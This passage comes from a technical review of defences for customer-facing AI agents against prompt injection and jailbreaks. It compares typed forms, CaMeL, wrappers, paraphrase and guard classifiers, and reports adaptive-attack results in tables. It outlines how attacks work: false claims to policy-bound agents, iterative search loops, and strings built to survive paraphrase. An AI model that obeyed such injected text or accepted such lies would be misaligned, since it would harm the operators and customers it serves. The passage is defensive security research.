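| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Each test used one fixed attack text, but the zeros don't depend on its wording because the channel can't carry instructions. Jacob and colleagues assume an honest user. Applying the same channel to the user's own message should block smuggled instructions equally well, but a dishonest user would still have other options.

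### What a dishonest customer can still do

The model that fills in the form can make mistakes, and an attacker can provoke them. For example, a message might lead it to choose "cancel" in a conversation about opening hours. This matters little if every permitted action is safe for the logged-in customer to take, but it matters more if the attacker gets someone else to paste in the message, because the code will then cancel that person's booking. The program can ask the customer to confirm before it cancels anything.

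A free-text field can carry an attack to any model that reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a diner who books a table and, under dietary preferences, asks for a list of all the allergies that earlier customers recorded. The shop may still want a free-text field for access notes, such as a narrow staircase. The program can store the note and show it only to the fitter, so that no model with access to anything useful to an attacker reads it. A model's free-text summary can also carry an attack forward. In their design for a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prevent this by giving the summary of a patient's symptoms a fixed structure with no open text.

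The most serious problem is that users can enter false values of the right type, which Jacob and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't stop. For example, if the shop adds a field for whether a lamp arrived broken, a customer who dropped the lamp can answer yes.

Lies like this work well on agents that accept them without checking. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built an automated attacker that studies an airline's rules and plans what to claim and what to leave out. To cancel a ticket that doesn't allow it, for example, the attacker might claim to have bought insurance. In 20 airline scenarios with GPT-4o as the agent, it got the forbidden action 70.0% of the time with one attempt. Just asking worked 42.5% of the time, and using the DAN persona worked 35.0% of the time. Without the part that plans the false claims, the attacker's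 rate fell to 46.6%, so most of its advantage came from lying.

Prompts gave limited protection. The best of the three defences Nakash and colleagues tested was repeating the relevant rules before every reply, but averaged over five models, the attacker still succeeded in more than 80% of scenarios within four attempts. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to jailbreak.

A typed program can do better here if the code looks up facts itself. The airline has a record of who bought insurance, so the form needs no field for it, and the cancellation function can refuse any ticket without insurance, however persuasive the user is. The shop can look up order dates and earlier refunds in the same way, but it has no record of who broke the lamp. For that it needs a photograph, a refund limit or a member of staff.

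Permitted actions can also do harm when repeated. A prankster could book all 40 slots with genuine orders and cancel them the night before. Each form would be valid, so the code needs a limit on bookings per customer.

### What honest customers lose

A customer who asks whether the fitter can also look at a wobbly shelf will get "other", because nobody anticipated that request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list such false refusals as the main drawback of the action-selector pattern. Replies also become less personal, because a reply that never depends on the customer's words can't address a worry the customer mentioned in passing.

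How much performance the agent loses depends on how much of the task fits into the fields. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, meeting times fitted perfectly and the agent lost no performance. Bug reports did not, and the share of bugs fixed fell by about a third, even though the form included file names, line numbers and a long list of bug types. That form also took considerable testing to design.

So a typed form suits an agent with a short list of jobs, such as bookings, returns or order tracking. It works very badly for a general assistant or a tutor, which needs to handle free text to do its job. A shop can use both approaches by letting a model without access to tools or secrets answer free-text questions about sofas, while every action goes through the form. That model couldn't issue a refund, though it could still write something embarrassing.

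### CaMeL and the malicious user

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system that puts a model inside a program for security. It assumes an honest user and untrusted data. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before every tool call.

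Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to email a summary of the latest delivery note to the address on the account. The privileged model writes a short program:

1. Fetch the delivery note.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise it.
3. Email the summary to the account's address.

If the note contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's details elsewhere, only the quarantined model receives it. The instruction can distort the summary, but it can't add a step or change the address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

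This separation does not guard against jailbreaks, because the privileged model takes its plan from the user's message, and in a jailbreak that message is the attack. If a customer persuades the model to plan an undeserved refund, the interpreter will run the plan unless a policy forbids it. A request for dangerous information may involve no tool call at all, which leaves the interpreter nothing to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that designs of this type still allow attacks in the user's own prompt.

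CaMeL's assumption is reasonable for a personal email assistant, whose user already has full access to the mailbox and gains nothing by attacking the assistant. A public-facing agent acts for the shop, with powers the customer doesn't have. The shop therefore has to write the plan itself in advance and treat the customer's message as untrusted data.

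## What happens when the attacker adapts

Many of the success rates so far come from prompts that researchers wrote against undefended models and then replayed against a defence. A real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. Four studies from March 2025 to November 2026 measured how well reminders, markers, paraphrase and optimised strings work against attackers who keep trying. Most of these defences did much worse than in static evaluations, though a few still gave useful protection.

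### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate messages.
2. Score: send them to the defended system and rate how close each reply comes to the goal.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use them to improve the next round.

A person, a language model or a gradient-based search can run this loop. Even crude proposals can work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, describes a test in which an injected instruction got Gemini 2.0 to leak a passport number in 4% of test conversations. The researchers then randomly removed vowels and changed capitalization, keeping the best version each time. After 100 steps, the instruction worked in 32% of conversations.

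Scoring attempts is often the hardest step. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, the search is little better than guessing. In one attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search could build on near misses.

Attackers differ in what they can see:

- A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients.
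- A black-box attacker with probabilities sends messages and sees how likely the model considered each possible token.
- A black-box attacker with text only sees the replies.

The furniture shop's customers see only text, but they could still learn how the defence works if the operator uses a published method or the model reveals its system prompt. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone describes it online.

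A static evaluation covers only messages that already exist, but an operator wants to know about the ones people will send next. DeepMind reports that it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, then replayed a large set of prompts that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0. They worked 18% of the time on the new model. But when the researchers developed attacks against Gemini 2.5 directly, one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar task. They write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test.

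No test can prove that a defence is robust. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when more effort went into the attack.

### What repeated attempts do

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bayoumi and colleagues provide a way to check this formula against real attacks. They ran 300 harmful requests once each, then let a second language model, Mistral-7B, make up to ten attempts at each. The "layered" defence combines markers, a reminder and a check on the answer. The third column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate:

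| Model and defence | One static attempt | Ten attempts, if independent | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 98% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 23.3% | 93% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 20.3% | 90% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 64% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 91% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 8.0% | 57% | 16.3% |
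| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 7.0% | 52% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 34% | 11.7% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, mainly because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose half of an attacker's goals have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is 5%, for which the formula predicts 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The true figures are 33% and 50%, because no number of attempts achieves the impossible half. In general, if goal i has chance pᵢ and the average chance is p̄, then:

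average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^n

Attempts at the same goal also affect each other. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the chance that each attempt works, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of success within n attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

An attacker's chance of success on later attempts rises if they learn from failures and falls if they keep reusing a failed idea. So an operator has to measure the success rate over ten attempts, because it can't be calculated from the rate for one.

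The two Llama rows for single defences show how wrong such a calculation can be. After one attempt, spotlighting and the self-reminder let through similar shares of attacks, 7.0% and 8.0%. After ten, spotlighting lets through almost twice as many as the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data, whereas a safety reminder gives the attacker less to argue with. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. On Qwen, the two defences' results were too similar to tell apart.

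Ten attempts also give the judge ten chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, up to about 10% of goals could count as successes by accident. Bayoumi and colleagues say that judging errors don't affect their comparisons because one classifier scored everything. That argument is reasonable when comparing defences at the same number of attempts, but less so when comparing one attempt with ten.

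### How much protection was left

Of the four studies, only Bayoumi and colleagues' is devoted to jailbreaks. They conclude that static tests on Qwen show "roughly three times more protection" than the defences provide against ten attempts. This conclusion confuses the number of attacks that get through with the number a defence prevents. On Qwen, the layered defence prevented 24 successful attacks per 100 goals at one attempt and 29 at ten. Attacks on the undefended model also succeeded much more often at ten attempts, so there were more to prevent.

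A fairer measure is the share of undefended successes that each defence prevented, calculated here from the same rates:

| Model and defence | Prevented, one attempt | Prevented, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 71% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 63% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 68% | 34% |
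| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 82% | 75% |

On this measure, protection fell by roughly 40% to 50% for all three defences on Qwen and for spotlighting on Llama. The self-reminder on Llama, a single sentence after the user's message, lost no protection. Even with ten attempts allowed, it prevented about two thirds of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. No other simple wrapper in the four studies did as well against jailbreaks. However, this result comes from only one small model, and attacks still succeeded on 16.3% of the goals.

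The attacker gained little from reading the replies. In a control experiment with Qwen on 100 goals, Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies and told the attacking model only that each attempt had failed. It still achieved 70 goals against the undefended model and 41 against the layered defence, compared with 72 and 48 when it could read the replies. Neither difference is statistically significant. Most of the rise therefore came from trying again, so an operator can't expect vaguer refusals to help much. A stronger attacking model might learn more from the replies than Mistral-7B did.

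When the researchers repeated the attack with a new random seed, the totals were again 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the individual goals changed outcome. Ten attempts at the same forbidden request may well give a different result in another run.

The check on the answer explains most of the layered defence's advantage over spotlighting alone. The target model rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and judges whether it is harmful. On Qwen, 20.3% of single attempts succeeded against spotlighting alone and 18.3% succeeded against the two wrappers together, so the second wrapper added almost no protection. Adding the check cut the rate to 9.7%. Wrappers tend to fail together because they all rely on the model following an added instruction. Of the goals that succeeded against spotlighting on Qwen after ten attempts, 73% also succeeded against the self-reminder.

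However, the check is limited by the model's judgement. When the attacker had ten attempts, the layered defence let through 45.0% of goals on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. On Llama, its lead over the self-reminder alone was small enough to be due to chance.

An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to select which messages to protect, so that the defence would not affect ordinary customers. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The later version has no classifier and protects every message.

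This raised false refusals. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the rates were:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 19.6% | 25.6% |

Bayoumi and colleagues write that the layered defence's protection does not come from refusing more, because refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts hardly changed. But those refusal rates were already 88.5% and 96.5%, and refusals of the harmless prompts doubled on Qwen and tripled on Llama. The self-reminder's good result on Llama also came with nearly three times as many false refusals, so some of its protection may come from general caution.

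Most of the layered defence's false refusals came from the wrappers; the answer check caused 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. Using the check alone might therefore be a better trade-off, but the study did not test this.

It also did not include an adaptive attack on paraphrase, because the researchers ran adaptive attacks only on the single defences that did better in the static test. In that static test, paraphrase lowered the success rate from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama. An attacker with ten attempts would probably have shrunk even these reductions, since paraphrase gave little protection against PAIR in Kaneko and colleagues' tests.

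### Stronger attacks on wrappers

Mistral-7B is a weak attacker by current standards, and ten attempts is a small number. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used much stronger attacks on 12 published defences. Three were wrappers (spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO). The others were specially trained models, guards, and methods that detect injections with a hidden test. None of the 12 used paraphrasing or voting.

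Spotlighting and sandwiching were tested against prompt injection in AgentDojo. A search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new injections based on earlier attempts and their scores, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases. The table compares this attack with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

| Model | No defence: fixed | No defence: search | Spotlighting: fixed | Spotlighting: search | Sandwiching: fixed | Sandwiching: search |
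|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% | 4% | 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from spotlighting on SecAlign, where the fixed attack worked only 5% of the time with no defence. On Gemini, spotlighting did not look very strong even against the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time.

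GPT-5 Mini is an exception in the other direction. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%, a large drop even allowing for the small sample of 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would close the gap. They may be right, but this result doesn't fit their statement that these wrappers add no robustness. Sandwiching made much less difference on the same model.

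Sandwiching fails because many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request then gives the model another reason to take that step.

The RPO test used jailbreaks, and the defence did worse. When Zhou and colleagues ran PAIR against RPO, their own defence, on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench and succeeded 96% of the time with a gradient attack and 98% with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model received a description of RPO and then wrote prompts. For each goal it had 32 sessions of five attempts, and training updated its weights between sessions. One successful prompt used an ordinary spy story as a pretext and contained no odd tokens, much like the fiction and persuasion attacks that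 rewriters handled poorly.

The scoring for this attack used the target model's token probabilities, which a shop's customer would not normally see. Still, the attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, so the protective string can have stopped very few attempts.

People did better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who attacked AgentDojo scenarios without knowing which defence, if any, was in place. They produced 265 successful injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. In 29 scenarios covered by both the contest and the search, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the crowd because hundreds of people could try each scenario, but the best single participant also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

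### Attacks on paraphrase

DeepMind's report tests paraphrasing as a defence, though again only against prompt injection. A user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction to write the user's passport number into the event. The researchers used three attacks to generate the hidden text. Actor-Critic and Beam Search use the model's token probabilities, while TAP uses only its replies. The best text from each attack was tested on 500 new conversations and, with no defence, worked in 97% to 100% of them.

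The "fixed" columns show texts that the attacks optimised against the undefended model. The "adaptive" columns show texts optimised against each defence:

| Defence | Actor-Critic, fixed | Actor-Critic, adaptive | Beam Search, fixed | Beam Search, adaptive | TAP, fixed | TAP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 18.0% | 82.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Paraphrase | 53.0% | 31.2% | 17.6% | 4.8% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
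| Warning | 5.8% | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.8% |

Spotlighting looked effective against two of the three fixed attacks but failed against all three adaptive ones. Paraphrase gave almost no protection against TAP, which writes fluent instructions and whose success rate rose to 95.2%. Beam Search's success rate stayed low, as expected, because it adds random tokens that a paraphraser can't reproduce.

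Two of the attacks did worse after adapting to paraphrase. The report suggests that a defended model can give the search a noisy or misleading score. A paraphraser that rewords the text differently each time could well have this effect, because the attacker can't tell whether a change helped or the paraphraser just chose other words. This doesn't make the defence safer, since an attacker can reuse the older prompts. An evaluator who ran only the adaptive Beam Search would have reported a 4.8% attack success rate for a defence that TAP beats 95.2% of the time. Testers should run several attacks, replay the old prompts as well, and report the highest rate.

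Paraphrasing had looked effective in earlier static tests on Gemini 1.5, where Actor-Critic and Beam Search attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time and TAP attacks succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. It also did not reduce the quality of email summaries, though the researchers expect it to lose details in more complicated prompts.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, show that even optimised strings can survive paraphrase. They tested eight defences on 100 injection cases, using agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B:

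- three detectors, one of which blocks improbable text
- a warning in the prompt, delimiters, and sandwiching
- paraphrase
- extra training on failed attacks

Delimiters and sandwiching did not apply to the Llama agent. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. With no defence and no optimised string, plain injections had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. The Llama results are more striking because optimised attacks beat the defended agent far more often than plain injections beat the undefended one.

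Their two-stage attack on paraphrase builds on an idea from Jain and colleagues. The attacker first computes a string that makes the agent follow the injected instruction. Paraphrasing would normally destroy this string, so the attacker then computes a second one that makes the paraphraser copy the first string and the instruction unchanged. Strings computed without accounting for the paraphraser succeeded 53% of the time on Vicuna and 8% on Llama, while the two-stage strings succeeded 79% and 54% of the time.

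The attack needs white-box access to both the agent and the paraphraser, and in these tests the same small model did both jobs. A shop that rents its models through an API doesn't expose their gradients, so this attack is probably not its biggest worry. TAP's 95.2% is more relevant because TAP needs only text.

Zhan and colleagues' attacks were also weaker in more realistic settings. On 16 AgentDojo cases, where the prompts were almost four times as long, the attack on a prompted detector succeeded 31% of the time and the attack on the warning succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 56% without a defence. They did not test paraphrasing on these cases, and they did not measure how any of the defences affected ordinary tasks.

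### A warning that mostly worked

The warning in DeepMind's table performed best of any prompt transformation in these injection tests. It is a short instruction, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information. The most successful adaptive attack, TAP, got past it 10.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for spotlighting and 95.2% for paraphrase.

The warning's position seems to have mattered. Another defence put a description of injection attacks, with examples, before the retrieved text, and adaptive TAP succeeded against it 98.4% of the time. The researchers see placement as the main difference between the two. But the warning also named exactly what the attacker wanted, and a specific warning is much easier to enforce than a general instruction to ignore suspicious text.

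The warning also worked well in combination with training. TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone in this scenario, but only 6.2% of the time when the warning was added.

The drawback is that the model may also refuse when the user has a good reason to share private information, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent. The report acknowledges this problem but does not say how often it would occur. It also says the warning probably fits this simple test too closely, because every attack tried to leak one piece of data through a single tool call.

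The furniture shop could use the same idea in at least one case while blocking fewer legitimate requests. No customer ever needs the staff discount code, so an instruction after each message never to reveal it would block almost nothing legitimate. A rule that simple wouldn't work for refunds, because the agent has to grant some of them.

### From injections to jailbreaks

Most of the alarming numbers above concern prompt injection, including all the results from DeepMind and from Zhan and colleagues, and those from Nasr and colleagues for spotlighting and sandwiching. Only the RPO test and the experiments by Bayoumi and colleagues measured jailbreaks of a defence that acts on the prompt.

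It's hard to say whether jailbreaks should be easier or harder than prompt injections. An injection usually has to produce one exact tool call, with the right recipient and the right data. A jailbreak can succeed with any of a huge number of harmful answers, which makes partial progress easier to score. A jailbreaker also controls the entire message and sees the reply, whereas someone who plants an injection often has to practise on their own copy of the agent.

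Developers train models heavily to refuse harmful requests. A reminder can strengthen a refusal the model has already learned, which might be why the self-reminder did so well on Llama. But an injected instruction to send an email looks harmless by itself, so it may never trigger that training.

Researchers have also begun to design jailbreaks for defended models. In *One Model Transfer to All*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write jailbreaks that get past defences. They found that its prompts often beat defences it had not been trained against, including paraphrasing.

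None of the four main studies ran an adaptive jailbreak against paraphrase, included a voting defence, or tested an operator's own rules, such as a ban on inventing discounts. The designers of voting defences and rival teams have run adaptive tests of voting, but they relied mostly on PAIR, which is a weaker attack than the reinforcement learning used by Nasr and colleagues.

Nasr and colleagues had a better reason for leaving out CaMeL and similar fixed-program designs. Injected text can't change these programs' plans, so the attack was bound to fail in most scenarios. This counts in the designs' favour, but only against injection. The researchers add that the designs suit a limited set of tasks.

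### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still make the attack slower or more expensive. The researchers disagree about how much that matters.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they ask whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Some real security does depend on difficulty, as in cryptography, where breaking a code would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't offer comparable protection. The attack may also need to be worked out only once, because a text that works can be posted online for others to use without repeating the computation.

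DeepMind's report, by contrast, argues that several layers of defense together will reduce the risk even if each one is imperfect. DeepMind doubts that training alone can fully solve the problem, so it aims to make attacks harder, more expensive and easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they regard guards as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The measured costs are low enough to favour the sceptics:

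| Study | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Bayoumi and colleagues | About four minutes per goal on one consumer graphics card |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini* | Under $10 for a highly successful text against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Zhan and colleagues | About 30 minutes per string on one data-centre processor |
| Nasr and colleagues | A median of 14 queries per success against spotlighting or sandwiching on Gemini 2.5 Pro |

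Without a defence, the median on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 queries, so each wrapper forced the attacker to make about one extra attempt. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting raised the median from 58 to 73.5 and stopped more attacks. In DeepMind's test, TAP found its best text after 4,320 queries on the undefended model and after 1,080 against paraphrase. These counts give no sign that paraphrase increases the number of queries an attack needs, but they don't show that it reduces the number either, because the search may find its best text early or late by chance.

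Evidence on whether attacks can be reused is mixed. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each one once against Llama with the same defence. Only 7% worked, so a jailbreak for one company's agent may be useless on another's. But an attacker who shares a trick for the furniture shop's agent only needs it to work on that agent. DeepMind's test is closer to this situation, and in it a single text got past the paraphrasing defence in 95.2% of new conversations.

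Increasing the effort an attack takes matters more when the attacker has little to gain and the operator can limit the number of attempts. Suppose a defence lowers the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 5%, and assume for simplicity that attempts are independent. An attacker with a hundred attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time with or without the defence. If the operator locks an account after five refused requests, the defence lowers the attacker's chance from 67% to 23%. A prompt rewriter or reminder can make each attempt less likely to succeed, but this helps little unless ordinary code also limits the number of attempts.

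Someone who wants a £40 refund may give up at that point, particularly if each account needs a genuine order. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs to succeed only once, and can open new accounts or practise on a similar model at home. Making such an attack somewhat harder is therefore much less useful than preventing it.

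## Costs, and how transformations compare and combine with other safeguards

A defence that some attacks get past can still be worth having if it adds little overhead and stops attacks that other safeguards miss. Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, and sorted them into input guards, output guards and prompt modifications. The only prompt modifications they went on to test against attacks were wrappers, such as reminders and protective strings.

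They ran the attacks on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, two old models that attackers beat often enough to show differences between defences. Their main measure is the average relative fall in attack success:

average cut = mean of (rate before − rate after) ÷ rate before

The mean gives equal weight to ten pairs, five attacks on each of two models. AlpacaEval measures answer quality by having a judge model compare a system's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's. The score is the share of comparisons the system wins, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. Luo and Han report the average percentage change in that score on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so the safety and quality figures come from different models.

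| Defence | Type | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Prompt modification | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| RPO | Prompt modification | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Sample refusals | Prompt modification | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Self-reminder | Prompt modification | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Sample refusals and self-reminder | Prompt modification | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Filter for improbable text | Input guard | 19.2% | −8.9% |
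| Prompt Guard 2 | Input guard | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Input guard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | Input guard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| All four input guards | Input guard | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output guard | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| All four output guards | Output guard | 87.6% | −9.1% |

Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with only 86 million parameters, stopped far more attacks than the best pair of prompt modifications, with almost no loss in quality.

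The self-reminder's 18.1% average is also misleadingly high because more than half of it comes from one of the ten pairs, odd strings computed with DSN on GPT-3.5, where the attack success rate fell from 94% to 3%. The other nine pairs average 9.4%. The study did not include a paraphraser, and SmoothLLM ranked too low on answer quality to reach the attack tests.

The evaluation behind these figures was close to static, since four of the five attacks used fixed templates or strings computed in advance. Only ReNeLLM uses a second model to write new prompts as it runs, and guards often did worst against it. With Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together, the other four attacks achieved at most 10% of their goals, but ReNeLLM still achieved 43% on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. Luo and Han chose their attacks on undefended models and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.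 Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past guards too, so an operator shouldn't expect a 95% cut against a determined attacker.

### The recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend a different stack for each of three priorities:

| Priority | Safeguards | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, self-reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
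| Answer quality | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |

They measured the delay with Llama 3.1 8B on one data-centre processor. It can be negative because a blocked message needs no answer.

They then tried the stacks on two newer small models with 200 different goals. Without a defence, neither model refused any of XSTest's harmless prompts.

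| Model and priority | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, answer quality | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low memory | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer quality | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
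| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low memory | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The averages can be misleading. With the answer-quality stack, Gemini has a higher score than GPT-5.4-mini, even though 38 of 1,000 attacks succeeded on Gemini and only three of 1,000 on GPT-5.4-mini. DSN achieved only four of 200 goals on GPT-5.4-mini without the defence, so the one goal it achieved with it took five points off that model's average.

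The low-memory stack had few false refusals on XSTest but the largest loss of quality. An input guard doesn't change the messages it lets through, so most of that loss probably comes from ordinary instructions that the guard blocked, a problem that XSTest alone would not have revealed.

### What a reminder adds to guards

Adding the self-reminder to the rest of the security stack increased the average reduction in attack success only from 95.9% to 97.4%. Of 1,000 attacks, 41 succeeded without the reminder and 25 with it. The whole gain came from a few attack methods, mainly SequentialBreak, which buries the request among other tasks. SequentialBreak's successes fell from 34 to 11 with the reminder, while ReNeLLM's rose from 2 to 12. The reminder also lowered answer quality by one point and slightly shortened the delay.

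With two output guards and no input guards, adding the reminder left the average cut at 83.7% and lowered answer quality by a further two points. Luo and Han note that a modified message can affect how an output guard behaves, which might explain why some attacks succeeded more often with the reminder. A reminder adds so little overhead that it is worth trying, but the operator should test it with the guards it will run beside.

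### A second comparison

Hong and colleagues ran a broader test on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks that search for a working prompt could query the defended system, which makes this test harder than Luo and Han's. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Defence | Models | Attack success, before → after | Multiple-choice accuracy | Instructions followed | Time per run |
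|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Six hosted | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | −60.0 | 15 s |
| SmoothLLM | Six hosted | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | −9.7 | 104 s |
| Simple output filter | Six hosted | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | −54.1 | 9 s |
| RPO | Five local | 37.9% → 41.2% | −1.8 | −7.2 | 13 s |
| PrimeGuard | Five local | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 | −9.9 | 24 s |

RPO did very little against most attacks in both studies. In Hong and colleagues' test it seemed to help attackers, turning a safe answer into a harmful one in 17.7% of cases, but there was no clear effect with a second judge. SmoothLLM prevented about 14% of otherwise successful attacks on the hosted models, which is within the range Luo and Han found for single prompt modifications. It was also the slowest defence tested.

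Each trained guard that reached Luo and Han's attack tests lowered answer quality by less than 10% when used alone. Hong and colleagues' output filter ruined most answers, but it replaces any answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase with a refusal. This blocks almost anything helpful, so we can infer little about trained guards from its results.

Back-translation's losses may come from answering the guessed request instead of the user's, as Hong and colleagues' version can do. No model can work out a multiple-choice question from the answer "B". Wang and colleagues found only a modest drop in quality when they used the guessed request just to decide whether to refuse. If that is the cause, the losses illustrate what happens when a rewriter replaces the user's message with a wrong guess.

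PrimeGuard, which routes each request according to its apparent intent and risk, had the best balance in the table. Luo and Han did not test it.

### What a transformation costs

A rewriter has to finish before the target model can start, so the customer waits for both. An input guard can run at the same time as the target model, while the software holds back the reply until the guard approves the message. Wrappers add almost no delay.

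Lost detail is harder to notice than a refusal. Back-translation raised refusals of multiple-choice questions by 5.3 points while accuracy fell by 78.5 points, so an operator who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the damage. A furniture shop should check whether order numbers, dates, quantities and conditions survive rewriting. Wrappers keep these details but can make the model more cautious, as the self-reminder did to Llama in Bayoumi and colleagues' tests.

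Small changes of meaning can be serious in some messages:

- A customer who writes "I am rejecting the goods" may be exercising a legal right. "The customer wants to return a lamp" loses that.
- A patient writes, "I'm not allergic to penicillin, but my son is, and this is for him." A summary that keeps only the first half is dangerous.
- In German, "eventuell" means "possibly". A rewriter that confuses it with "eventually" turns a customer who might cancel an order into one who will.

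An agent that handles such messages should give the model the original text, or show the customer the rewritten request and ask them to confirm it before acting.

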